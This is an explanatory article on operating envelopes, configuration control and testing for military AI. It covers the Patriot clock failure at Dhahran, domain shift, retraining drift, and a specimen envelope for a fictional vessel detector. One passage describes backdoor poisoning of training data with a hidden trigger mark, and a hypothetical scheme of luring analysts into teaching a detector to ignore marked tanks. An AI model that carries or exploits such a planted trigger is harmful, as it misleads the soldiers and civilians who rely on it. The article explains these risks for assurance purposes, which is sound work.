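# Certified operating envelopes and configuration control for deployed military AI

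## What are operating envelopes and configuration control?

An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which tests have shown that a system works acceptably: the environment, the task, the targets, the sensors, the users and any time limits. Configuration control means keeping a system at an approved version and changing it only through a recorded decision. Engineers developed both ideas for aircraft and missiles, decades before armed forces began fielding machine-learning models (making them available for operational use, as opposed to tests and exercises). Together, the two should ensure that soldiers have the version of a military AI system that passed the tests and use it only in conditions where the tests apply.

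### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 American soldiers and wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A battery of Patriot air defence missiles guarding the air base there did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a General Accounting Office (GAO) report to Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

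Once a Patriot radar has detected a missile, the computer uses the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The radar then processes only the echoes from the range gate, a limited area around that point, so the system cannot detect a Scud outside the gate.

The battery's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, as one third is in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Arnold (2000), in *The Patriot Missile Failure*, works through the consequence. The stored value fell short of a true tenth by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the clock had counted 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths, and 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 comes to about 0.34 seconds. GAO gives 0.3433 seconds and shows how the error grew with running time:

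| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shifts in the last column imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second. Arnold uses 1,676 metres per second for a Scud, which would make the final shift about 575 metres. The battery at Dhahran would have lost its target at either speed, because the system did so at a shift of roughly 137 metres, after some 20 hours, and the battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

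The Army had designed Patriot for use in Europe, where it would shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2 and avoid detection by moving after a few hours at one site. In the Gulf, the batteries sat in permanent positions and faced Scuds flying at about Mach 5. On February 11, the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to time, and the system stopped tracking at 50 percent, so the data implied a limit of 20 hours. Army officials did not calculate this limit because they presumed that no unit would run its battery long enough for the shift to matter. On February 21, the office warned users about "very long run times" but did not specify a number of hours. Switching the system off and on again would have reset its clock and taken 60 to 90 seconds.

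The project office had by then corrected the software, and it released the new version on February 16. The Army did not get it to Dhahran until February 26, the day after the attack. Officials attributed the delay to arranging air and ground transport in wartime.

This software contained no AI, and its error was predictable to four decimal places. The case still shows both halves of the problem, because the system was used beyond the conditions its designers had expected and the update came too late.

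The Patriot failure may also be a case of an update doing harm. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), pointed out that the clock error alone cannot explain the miss. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are short by the same 0.0001 percent, the difference between them is also short by only 0.0001 percent, which is negligible. Skeel's explanation for why the errors did not cancel is that one of the wartime modifications had introduced a more accurate conversion routine, which the programmers had inserted in only some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the full 0.34-second error in the result. Skeel credits this to "further inquiries" without saying who answered them, and GAO does not mention it. But the clock error could not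 have caused the miss without some such mismatch. If Skeel is right, the failure was a regression, a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one did not.

A correct clock might not have saved the barracks. Skeel also notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### From the flight envelope to the operating envelope

The word "envelope" comes from aviation. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and load factors (the ratio of lift to weight, which rises in a tight turn) within which it can fly safely. During a test programme, the term means only the part of the design's supposed capability that test flights have already demonstrated. Test pilots begin in the middle and work outwards, and each successful flight confirms a little more of what the designers calculated.

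The narrower meaning is the one that matters for certification. This envelope marks the limit of the conditions in which evidence shows the system works, though the system may well keep working somewhat beyond it. After twelve hours of continuous operation, a Patriot battery was already outside its designers' expectations. By GAO's figures, it would still have tracked a Scud then but not at 21 hours, and the crew had no way to tell the two situations apart.

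For an AI system, the envelope has more dimensions, and most of them are harder to measure than airspeed. The envelope for a hypothetical model that finds vehicles in drone video might specify daylight, open desert, flight below 3,000 metres, one named camera, six types of vehicle, operators who have completed a certain course, and missions of up to four hours. An altimeter can confirm the altitude, but no instrument measures whether the terrain is open desert. A drone can cross from desert into farmland without anyone deciding to leave the envelope.

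### Where configuration control came from

Configuration control began with missile test failures. In the late 1950s the US Air Force was rushing to develop its first intercontinental missiles by designing, testing and producing them in parallel, an approach it called concurrency. In the first series of Atlas test flights, three succeeded and five failed. Johnson (2002) reports in *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation* that engineers investigating the failures found a number of cases where the missile on the launch pad did not match the design on paper. The launch organisation, the contractors or the Air Force had modified the hardware in the rush to fix problems, without recording the changes.

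The remedy drew on the practice of Boeing, the aircraft manufacturer, which already had a "change board" to make sure every affected department reviewed a proposed change. The Air Force established configuration control on its Minuteman missile in the autumn of 1959, extended it to Atlas in 1960 and issued its first general regulations in 1962. Johnson gives an example of why a board is necessary. If a power engineer raises a supply from 5 volts to 7, every component that draws on it has to change as well, and the engineer may not know all of them.

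Another reason missiles needed more paperwork than aircraft was that they had no crew. Brigadier General Charles Terhune, who had been technical director of the missile programme, observed in 1960 that an aircraft's faults come to light over many flights because the crews want to stay alive. Working in haste did not remove the need for paperwork either. Johnson's *The Secret of Apollo* quotes Lieutenant Colonel Benjamin Bellis as saying in 1962 that concurrency "requires MORE formality, not LESS".

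The discipline soon acquired a vocabulary, and a U.S. Air Force technical report of 1967 was already complaining that people could interpret the terms in different ways. Five of them matter most:

- The baseline is the approved version against which engineers compare every later change.
- A configuration item is any part of the system that its managers identify and control separately. In a Patriot battery the radar could be one and the tracking software another.
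- The change board is the group, with members from every affected organisation, that approves or rejects each proposed change. On the missile programmes a proposal also had to state its cost and its effect on the schedule.
- The status record lists the approved versions, the changes under consideration and how far the installation of each approved change has got.
- An audit compares the actual item with its documents, which is the check that the early Atlas missiles would have failed.

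Practitioners call the whole set of tasks, planning included, configuration management. The standard reference for American defence programmes is MIL-HDBK-61, a handbook first published in 1997. Its 2001 revision, *MIL-HDBK-61A*, quotes a regulation of the US Department of Defense (called the Department of War since late 2025) that required "a complete audit trail of decisions and design modifications". The Department of Defense (2020) describes the current revision as guidance that nobody can cite as a requirement. Obligations come from contracts. A defence contract can impose on a supplier the requirements in a companion document to EIA-649, an industry standard that dates from the 1990s. NASA, the US space agency, has adopted its own version and warns, citing the standard, that poor configuration management can lead to the release of unsafe products.

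### What is different about a trained model

Nobody can audit a trained model the way GAO audited the software that failed at Dhahran. GAO's staff read the assembly-language programs for tracking and engagement, examined the machine instructions that caused the error, and repeated the key calculations to check the correction. They did not have to rely on the Army's account of what went wrong.

An image-recognition model learns to tell a truck from a tank through training, and whatever rules it follows come from that process rather than from a programmer. A training algorithm runs the model on many examples, measures the error in its outputs, and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce that error. The weights are the numbers that determine the model's output for each input. A small vision model has millions of them, and a large language model has hundreds of billions or more. No single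 weight stands for "tank". Researchers can recover parts of a model's internal structure, but not a complete list of rules that an auditor could check against a specification. Because the model's behaviour comes from its training data, it also reflects the faults in that data. For example, if every tank in the training images stands on sand, the model may have learned to detect sand instead of tanks.

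Changing a model is also different from changing a program. A corrected subroutine affects only the parts of a program that call it. (Skeel's account of the Patriot shows that engineers can get even this wrong.) A model uses largely the same weights for every input. Write the model's output for an input *x* as *f*(*x*; *w*), where *w* is the full list of weights, and suppose that retraining changes the weights by a small amount *d*. The output then changes by approximately

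*f*(*x*; *w* + *d*) − *f*(*x*; *w*) ≈ ∇*f* · *d*,

where ∇*f* measures how sensitive the output for that particular *x* is to each weight. Nothing makes this product zero for the inputs that the engineers wanted to leave alone. Retraining on snow scenes can therefore alter the results for desert scenes. Most of the alterations will be tiny, but an image that the old model only just classified as a civilian truck may end up on the other side of the line. There is no way to see this from the list of changed weights, since nearly all of them may have changed. Someone has to run the tests again.

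How often that is necessary depends on whether the model keeps learning after approval. A frozen model's weights stay fixed, so it remains the model that the testers examined, though it can still fail when the conditions of use differ from those of training and testing (domain shift). A model that learns in service keeps adjusting its weights on operational data, and each adjustment produces an untested version. Unintended changes in behaviour that result from this learning, or from deliberate retraining, are called learning drift.

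Operating envelopes and configuration control rely heavily on test and evaluation, the military term for measuring whether a system meets its requirements in laboratories, on ranges and with real users. Testing supplements code inspection for conventional software, but it provides most of the available evidence about a trained model, even though it covers only a sample of the conditions the model could encounter.

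### Which systems are safety-relevant

A military AI system is safety-relevant if a wrong or missing output could contribute to death, injury or the loss of something that protects people. Weapons are the obvious case, since a target-recognition model can label a bus as a missile launcher. An air-defence system may fire at a friendly aircraft or fail to fire at an incoming missile, as happened at Dhahran.

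The category also includes systems that are not weapons. A navigation model that loses its position can take a drone into a civil air corridor or over a border. A maintenance model can pass a helicopter gearbox that is about to fail. Decision-support systems summarise intelligence, rank possible targets or recommend a course of action. They injure nobody directly, because a person takes the decision, but that person may have only minutes and may see only the summary. If the summary leaves out a report that a family has moved into a target building, the person will decide without knowing the family is there.

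Software for payroll or routine letters falls outside the category. A general-purpose language model is harder to classify because the same model may draft letters and compare strike options. Classifying the use therefore makes more sense than classifying the product, which is one reason the envelope has to name tasks and users as well as weather and terrain.

### The chain of safeguards

The two ideas combine into five steps, and the order matters.

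The first step is certification, in which testers establish the conditions where a particular version works acceptably and record both the conditions and the version. A certificate that names only one of them is of little use. Next, an official with the power to accept the remaining risk authorises that version for use within that envelope. For Patriot, an official could have asked at this stage whether a system built to move every few hours could stay in one place for days.

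Once the system is in service, someone or something has to monitor whether it is still inside the envelope. A timer with an alarm would have been enough at Dhahran. US commanders had declined to attach portable data recorders to their Patriot batteries because they feared the recorders would cause an unexpected shutdown, so the warning data came from Israeli units that used them.

The fourth step is to control changes. Engineers test each proposed version against the baseline, and the change board decides whether to release it. A material change, one so large that the earlier approval no longer covers the system, goes back to certification. During the Gulf conflict, the project office modified Patriot's software six times. Each installation took a battery out of action for at least an hour or two, which gave commanders a reason to delay updates.

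The last element is a record of which version each unit is running, who approved it and for what conditions. On the morning of February 25, such a record would have shown that a battery at Dhahran was still running the old software, nine days after the release of the corrected version.

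## Why does a tested model fail in new conditions or after retraining?

A model that passed its tests can fail later because its operating conditions have changed (domain shift) or because the model itself has changed (learning drift). Reinstalling the approved version fixes learning drift but not domain shift. The usual fix for domain shift is to retrain the model on data from the new conditions, and learning drift often results from this retraining.

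### Three forms of domain shift

Let *x* be an input, such as a radar image, and *y* its correct label, such as "tank". The training distribution *P*(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of each combination of input and label in the data that developers use for training and testing. The field distribution *Q*(*x*, *y*) gives the same probabilities for the place where soldiers use the model. A test of the model *f* estimates its error rate under *P*:

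*R*(*P*) = Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) · [*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*],

where the bracket equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the sum runs over all combinations. Soldiers experience *R*(*Q*). If *P* and *Q* are the same, a large enough test predicts the error rate in the field. Domain shift is any difference between them.

The probability of a combination splits in two ways. It equals *P*(*x*) · *P*(*y* | *x*), the chance of meeting an input times the chance that a given label is right for it. It also equals *P*(*y*) · *P*(*x* | *y*), the chance of meeting a class of object times the chance that the object looks a certain way. Three parts can therefore shift:

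| Form of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the inputs (covariate shift) | How often each kind of input appears | The right label for each input | Snow covers the ground, or the drone carries a new camera |
| In class frequencies (label shift) | How common each class of object is | How objects of each class look | A patrol area has far fewer tanks than the test range |
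| In the relation between input and label (concept shift) | The right label for a given input | Possibly the inputs themselves | An object that looks like a launcher is now often a plywood decoy |

Small changes in conditions can shift a model's inputs. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) notes that raising a radar sensor shortens the shadows that targets cast in its images. In sonar images, mud, fine sand, gravel and rock each reflect sound differently and alter a target's texture and outline, so the survey images in *SCTD 3.0* (2026) cover all four.

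Such a shift can raise a model's error rate even when the right label for every input stays the same, because the model makes more errors on some kinds of input than on others. Suppose a detector is wrong on 2 percent of clear images and 30 percent of foggy ones. If 5 percent of the test images are foggy, its measured error rate is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30 = 3.4 percent. On a coast where 60 percent of images are foggy, the rate becomes 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 30 = 18.8 percent. Testers can calculate this in advance for any mix of conditions they have measured, but not for snow if the test set contained none, because they have no error rate for it.

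A new type of vehicle fits the scheme awkwardly. Formally, it is a class whose frequency has risen from zero. But many recognition models choose from a fixed list of labels and assign them probabilities that add up to one, so a vehicle that is not on the list still gets one of the listed labels.

### The same detector with fewer targets

The effect of class frequency is easy to underestimate. The table shows how an example detector would perform on 1,000 objects in two places. The detector raises an alarm for 95 percent of real targets (its sensitivity) and no alarm for 95 percent of other objects (its specificity).

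| | Test range, 30% real targets | Patrol area, 2% real targets |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 300 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 285 | 19 |
| Other objects | 700 | 980 |
| False alarms | 35 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 285 of 320, or 89% | 19 of 68, or 28% |

In symbols, if *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *π* the share of objects that are real targets, the share of alarms that are right is

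*sπ* / (*sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*)).

The detector is the same in both columns. Its overall accuracy is also 95 percent in both, so a report that gave only accuracy would not show the problem. But an operator who learned on the range to trust the alarms would be wrong about seven times in ten in the patrol area. For 89 percent of alarms to be correct there, as on the range, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.24 percent.

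The same factor of 21 corrects the confidence that a well-calibrated model reports. Confidence of 90 percent at the range means odds of 9 to 1. Dividing by 21 gives odds of 0.43 to 1, or 30 percent. This correction requires knowing what share of objects in the new area are targets, which in a war is often what the detector is supposed to help find out. It also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new area. They may change, since the other objects in a farming district will be tractors rather than the objects that staff placed at the range.

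### When the enemy chooses the conditions

Unlike the weather, an enemy who has worked out how the model recognises things will try to exploit it. RBC-Ukraine's *Які ключові ризики несе ШІ на фронті* ("What key risks AI brings at the front"), an article from October 2026, describes attempts to fool recognition systems with camouflage, dummies and altered silhouettes. It also lists smoke, dust and odd camera angles as causes of error, but those are by-products of fighting. In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026) warn of opponents who mimic sounds to cause missed detections or false alarms.

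Dummies can produce all three forms of shift at once. Suppose the enemy places 100 of them in the patrol area described above, and the detector raises an alarm for 80. Of its 148 alarms, 19 (13 percent) are then correct. The dummies have changed both the inputs and the class frequencies. If a dummy's image matches that of the real thing, the relation between image and label has changed as well, and training on such images will not enable the detector to distinguish them.

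Unlike the weather, the enemy selects *Q*. If *A* is the set of field distributions the enemy can create, the error rate to worry about is the largest *R*(*Q*) for any *Q* in *A*. An average over test conditions is a poor estimate of that maximum. A weakness that appears in 1 percent of natural conditions will cause trouble about 1 percent of the time if nobody is looking for it, but an enemy who finds it can try to create those conditions in every engagement, against every unit that runs the same model. Testers therefore have to search for failures the way an enemy would, and their results go out of date whenever the enemy learns something.

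The enemy also has limits, because finding a weakness takes feedback, such as seeing which vehicles the drones ignored, and paint that defeats a camera may not work against radar. Still, developers can collect data in advance for a season, which repeats every year, but not for a trick nobody has tried yet.

### How much accuracy is lost

Radar gives the clearest measurements. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along a flight path into a detailed image of the ground, by day or night and through cloud. Since the 1990s researchers have tested vehicle recognition on MSTAR, an American set of images of ten military vehicles, mostly from one grassy location. Networks now score about 99 percent on it. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder replacement built at China's National University of Defense Technology, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds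 of scene. The team trained models on data that left out certain conditions, then tested them on those conditions. The table gives the results for SARATR-X, a network already trained on a large collection of radar images. Random guessing would score 2.5 percent.

| Difference between training and test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.4% |
| Radar band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6% |
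| Depression angle (how steeply the radar looks down) | 39.9% |
| Side from which the radar sees the vehicle | 26.4% |
| Scene (from open ground to city, factory and woodland) | 19.5% |

The smaller training sets for the altered conditions cannot be the main reason for the collapse in accuracy. The network learned from about 24,400 images in both the polarisation test and the depression-angle test, but scored 84.6 percent in the first and 39.9 percent in the second. Changing the radar band did the least damage, although it sounds like the most serious change. At least for this task, an operating envelope that specified the sensor but not the viewing angle would leave out the more important condition. Liu and colleagues did not test changes in resolution, to which radar images are also highly sensitive according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025).

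The networks that failed against a new backdrop may have been recognising the background rather than the vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this by blanking out the vehicle. Given only a thin frame of ground around the edge of each MSTAR image, a network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time. On Liu and colleagues' images, a network identified 63.3 percent of the vehicles after they had been blanked out. These networks resemble the imagined model in the previous section, which detected sand instead of tanks.

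Shaya then trained networks on open ground and tested them on the cluttered scenes. With whole images, accuracy was 96.8 percent on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8 percent on the new ones. Networks that saw only the background fell from 75.6 to 6.9 percent. With only the vehicle visible, accuracy on the new scenes was 30.8 percent, so removing the background recovered just 8 of the 74 percentage points lost. Liu and colleagues point to buildings and trees that hide part of a vehicle or add their own echoes. The "vehicle only" images also included some of the surroundings, since Shaya used a square 80 pixels wide and half the vehicles fit in a box of 45 pixels or less. The 96.8 percent score may also overstate the networks' ability because, as Shaya observes, images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly duplicates, which makes held-out images from the same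 scene easy to classify.

Shaya kept the number of training images constant and varied the angles at which the radar had taken them. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not improve accuracy.

Vilhurin and colleagues, who work at the Ukrainian company Zvook, tested something closer to operational use. The task was to recognise small drones by sound, using portable microphones about a metre above the ground. Zvook's existing model had learned from recordings made in field tests away from the fighting. The researchers ran it on winter recordings, partly from combat zones, and on spring recordings made only in combat zones and at locations new to the model:

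- In winter it detected 93.7 percent of the nine-second clips with a small drone in them, and 99.2 percent of its alarms were right.
- In spring it detected 59.9 percent, and 81.6 percent of its alarms were right. It missed about 1,020 of 2,545 drone clips.

Small drones made up between 4 and 5 percent of the clips in both sets, so class frequency does not explain the fall. Season, place and the amount of fighting all changed together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The researchers found a clue when they compared how a network represented the two sets internally. The drones sounded much the same in winter and spring, but the background noise had changed a great deal. Their best combination of models improved detection of the spring clips, but only to 73.9 percent.

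Computer-generated scenes can separate causes that field recordings mix together. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) pairs images of drones in bad weather with the same scenes in clear weather, so the weather is the only difference. Snow raised the detectors' miss rate by 15.8 percentage points, and fog raised it by 12.7. Falling leaves mainly added false alarms. Such images cannot establish whether real snow would have the same effect.

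Test scores may not show which of two models will do better in the field. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 versions of object detectors on photographs of replica landmines. The training images came from Italy and the unfamiliar ones from the United States. YOLOv12-Small scored best on familiar ground, with 0.908 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the American sites, RF-DETR-Large scored best, with 0.799, but it found only 67.5 percent of the mines. The paper also describes an earlier study in which a mine detector scored 99.3 percent when the test site was partly new to it and 71.5 percent when the site was entirely new.

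An apparent loss of accuracy at a new site can come from errors in the test labels. In their study, the original labels for the American images had the two types of mine swapped, so correct answers counted as errors. Fixing the labels raised the average score of one family of detectors by about 25 points.

Evidence from underwater settings is more limited. Studies that identify types of underwater acoustic signal often train and test models within a single sea trial, according to *Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition* (2026), so they don't test how those models perform in different waters.

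### How retraining damages a model

All the losses described so far occurred in models with fixed weights. Retraining on data from the new conditions is the obvious response and often works, but it creates a new model, which can be worse than the old one on cases that nobody checks.

Catastrophic forgetting is the best-known way for this to happen. If engineers update a desert model with nothing but images of snow, no part of the training calculation counts against a change that ruins its performance in the desert. Let *L*(*w*) be the average error on the old desert images, measured on a smooth scale. The original training brought the weights *w* close to a minimum of *L*, where the slope is almost zero, so for a small change *d* the increase in error is approximately

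*L*(*w* + *d*) − *L*(*w*) ≈ ½ *d*ᵀ*Hd*.

The matrix *H* describes how sharply the old error rises as the weights move in each direction. The weights can move far in some directions with little effect on the old error, while a small step in others raises it a lot. Training on snow alone follows the slope of the snow error and ignores *H*, so it can move the weights in these steep directions. Engineers can limit the increase in the old error by mixing old images into the new training data or by penalizing movement in the steep directions. Neither method guarantees that the model will still handle every old case correctly.

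The Ukrainian drone recordings provide an example of such a trade-off. After Vilhurin and colleagues mixed battlefield and other background noise into their training clips, the share of drone clips detected in the spring recordings rose from 45.3 to 76.9 percent. But in the winter recordings, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 100 to 72.6 percent, an increase from zero to roughly 300 false alarms. A developer who judged by the winter results would have rejected the most useful change in the project. Later adjustments to the network removed most of the false alarms.

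In another comparison, closer to a routine update, the researchers retrained one version on a larger set with about ten times as many small-drone clips. Its overall spring score, which combines missed drones and false alarms, rose only from 77.9 to 78.6 percent. Missed clips fell from about 830 to 670, but false alarms rose from about 145 to 350. Whether that is an improvement depends on what an alarm triggers, and a crew that has to take shelter each time may prefer the old version.

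Adding data for some classes can also hurt the others. Shaya trained networks on vehicles seen at a depression angle of 15 degrees and tested them at 60. When no vehicle type had training images at 60 degrees, accuracy was 22.4 percent. When 30 of the 40 types had such images, accuracy on the remaining ten was 9.0 percent, and the networks mislabeled 89.5 percent of the images of those ten as one of the 30. Apparently the networks had learned to treat the look of a 60-degree image as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30. Shaya trained these networks separately instead of updating one, so this is not forgetting in the strict sense. But an army that retrains on new images of the vehicles it meets most often would create the same imbalance.

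Repeatedly tuning a model for one theatre can also make it perform worse in others. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) give the example of a weapon whose developers trained it on data from many climates but validated it only in temperate Europe. Each round of adjustment fits the weapon more closely to Europe, and its performance in the tropics can decline even though its training data included them. They argue that this can happen but do not measure it.

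Feedback loops arise when a model's own outputs become its next training data. This shortcut is tempting because labelling by hand is slow. In the patrol area described earlier, 19 of 68 alarms were right. If engineers feed all 68 back as examples of targets, 72 percent of those examples are wrong, and the next model learns to raise the same false alarms with more confidence. Having analysts check every alarm corrects those labels but leaves the misses, because nobody reviews video in which the detector found nothing. If Zvook's model had labelled the spring recordings for its successor, it would have labelled about 1,020 clips of drones as background noise. A detector's misses tend to be the distant, noisy or unusual cases that the retraining was supposed to teach.

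People also mislabel data. Random mistakes tend to cancel out if there are enough examples, but a consistent mistake teaches the model a false rule. In the landmine photographs, Lekhak and colleagues found mines without labels, labels without mines, and boxes in the wrong place. Correcting these errors raised the scores of one family of detectors on familiar terrain by 14.6 to 19.6 points. Because the corrections covered both the training and the test images, the gain reflects both better training and more accurate scoring. The photographs also showed replica mines, and the researchers could check them frame by frame. An analyst labelling a burnt-out vehicle from a few seconds of drone video has less information and may never find out what the vehicle was.

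Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a model's training data. An attacker with access to the data can change labels, or add a small mark to a set of images and give them all the same wrong label, so that the finished model makes that mistake whenever the mark appears. The model will still pass ordinary tests, because they do not include the mark. An enemy in the field could also poison the data without having access to it. For example, the enemy could have civilian lorries drive past the drones for weeks with orange panels on their roofs. Analysts would correctly label the lorries as civilian, the next model would learn to classify vehicles with orange panels as civilian, and the enemy could then put the panels on tanks. This scenario is hypothetical, but it depends on the same tendency to learn from incidental features that Shaya measured in radar images.

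### What armed forces have disclosed

Little has been published about how accurate military AI is in real operations. One of the more direct accounts is in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision to help soldiers find and choose targets. Soldiers told the researchers they had noticed that an algorithm still worked but got worse as the weather changed. They went to the developers, who improved it for different kinds of weather. Probasco gives no figures, explaining that details of a system in use are not appropriate to publish. The account suggests that developers can fix a problem quickly once someone notices it, but it provides no evidence about declines that soldiers missed.

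The available figures are hard to interpret. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that an early Maven algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week after combat trials began. Ukraine's defence ministry put the share of enemy equipment that its Avengers system could identify in video streams at about 70 percent in 2025, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*. Neither account breaks its figure down by weather, season or terrain, so neither can show whether performance drops when conditions change. The Ukrainian figure is also a sensitivity reported without a false-alarm rate. As the patrol-area example showed, the share of alarms that are correct could therefore be almost anything.

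One reason for the gap is secrecy, since a published list of conditions in which a detector fails would help the enemy. The other is that measuring the share of targets a system missed requires someone to establish what was there, which in combat means reviewing hours of video or inspecting ground that the enemy may still hold. Vilhurin and colleagues could report a figure for the front line because people had listened to the recordings and labelled them. Without that work, a unit can count its alarms but not its misses, and most of the errors in the spring were missed drones.

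## How is an operating envelope defined and certified?

Certifying an operating envelope takes six steps. Engineers list the factors that affect the model's performance, set limits for each, choose which combinations of conditions to test, and decide how good the results must be based on the harm a failure could cause. They then run the tests and write an assurance case, a structured argument that the results show the system is acceptable for its stated use.

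### The operational design domain

The usual format for the first two steps comes from automated driving. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed the driving system to work in, such as driving on motorways with marked lanes in dry weather at up to 100 kilometres per hour. Outside those conditions, a person has to drive or the car has to stop.

An operating envelope covers only the part of the designers' intended domain that tests have confirmed. If developers design a ship detector for waves of up to 4 metres but test it only in waves of up to 2.5 metres, its envelope ends at 2.5 metres.

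*Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart of Airbus, sets out requirements for two hypothetical models. One finds the receiving aircraft in camera images during aerial refuelling. Its domain covers two types of aircraft, clear and cloudy skies, flights over sea and desert, and a range of roll angles. The paper then refines "clear and cloudy" into sunny and cloudy mornings and afternoons, and sorts images into these four conditions by average brightness. A limit is much more useful when engineers can measure it, although brightness alone can hardly distinguish morning from afternoon.

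The other model recognises military targets in infrared images, and its requirements show how easily a condition can get lost. The initial version covers desert, mountains, cities, coasts and forests, while the refined version lists snow, forest, sea, mountains and cities. The datasets take a fifth of their images from each environment on the refined list, so they would contain no desert images. This is only an illustration, and the process includes a review of refined requirements against the original ones, which ought to catch the omission. If the reviewers missed it, the model could enter service certified for desert without having been tested on desert images.

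Listing the factors is hard. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists ten for weather alone, from temperature to sun angle, and adds terrain, background clutter, enemy actions and friendly forces. Liu and colleagues' radar experiments showed that intuition is a poor guide to which factors matter, so engineers need exploratory tests before they can decide what the envelope must specify.

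### A specimen envelope

Take a fictional model, Tern 3.1, which marks vessels in video from a patrol drone so that an operator can decide whether to send a boat. Its envelope might look like this:

| Condition | Inside the envelope | Outside the envelope, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Tern 3.1, with frozen weights | Any other version (not tested) |
| Task | Marking vessels at least 10 metres long for an operator to check | Identifying a vessel's nationality, aiming weapons (not tested) |
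| Camera | The drone's standard daylight camera | Infrared camera (not tested) |
| Height | 300 to 1,500 metres | Above 1,500 metres (missed small vessels) |
| Sun | At least 10 degrees above the horizon | Lower sun (false alarms from glare), night (not tested) |
| Waves | Up to 2.5 metres | Higher waves (false alarms from whitecaps) |
| Visibility | At least 5 kilometres, no rain or snow | Fog, rain, snow (not tested) |
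| Place | One named sea, at least 2 kilometres from land | Harbours (false alarms), other seas (not tested) |
| Enemy action | No reports of decoys or camouflaged vessels | Decoys, camouflage (not tested) |
| Operators | Trained on Tern, watching one drone each | Untrained operators, several drones at once (not tested) |
| Time | Shifts of up to four hours, within 12 months of the tests | Longer shifts, older test results (not tested) |

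The last column separates conditions in which Tern failed, such as harbours, from those in which nobody tried it, such as rain. Both are outside the envelope, but the difference matters to a commander in an emergency.

The limit on enemy action is especially hard to check. Checking it depends on intelligence reports, and the enemy may be using decoys that no one has reported.

### Choosing the test points

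Five of Tern's limits concern physical quantities that testers can vary: height, sun angle, wave height, visibility and vessel length. If they divide each range into four bands, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Each added factor multiplies that number by four, so fifteen factors make about a billion combinations and twenty make about a trillion. This fits the Department of Defense guidebook's estimate that an autonomous system could face billions to trillions of combinations.

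Testers often reduce the number of flights by covering every pair of levels instead of every combination. Five factors with four levels each form ten pairs of factors, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels, so there are 160 pairs of levels to cover. One test flight sets all five factors and covers ten of these 160 pairs, so at least 16 flights are needed. Known mathematical methods can produce a set of 16 combinations that covers each pair exactly once.

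This will catch a model that fails on small vessels in high waves, but it may miss one that fails only on small vessels in high waves under a low sun, when the glinting whitecaps are about the size of a boat. The 16 combinations include 160 of the 640 such triples of levels and leave out 1,008 of the 1,024 full combinations.

Testers can do better by using early results to choose later tests. The guidebook recommends starting with large batches of cheap tests on single components, then concentrating the expensive tests where the outcome is in doubt, because a test yields little new evidence when the model is sure to fail or sure to succeed easily. However, a test set chosen this way has more hard cases than ordinary use, so its average error rate will not predict the error rate on patrol unless testers reweight the results.

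### Setting the pass criteria

The acceptable number of failures depends on the harm each one could cause. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* describes how the US Army's aviation and missile safety office looks for possible harms. Analysts consider four ways each control action in a system could be unsafe: it does not happen, it happens when it should not, it happens at the wrong time or out of order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon.

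Applying the method to Tern's marks on the screen gives four hazards. Tern could fail to mark a drifting boat, mark a wave and cause the patrol boat to leave its post to investigate, show a mark only after the drone has flown past, or remove a mark before the operator has looked. The method also covers hazards in which no component breaks. This suits trained models, because domain shift can make a model fail while every part works as designed.

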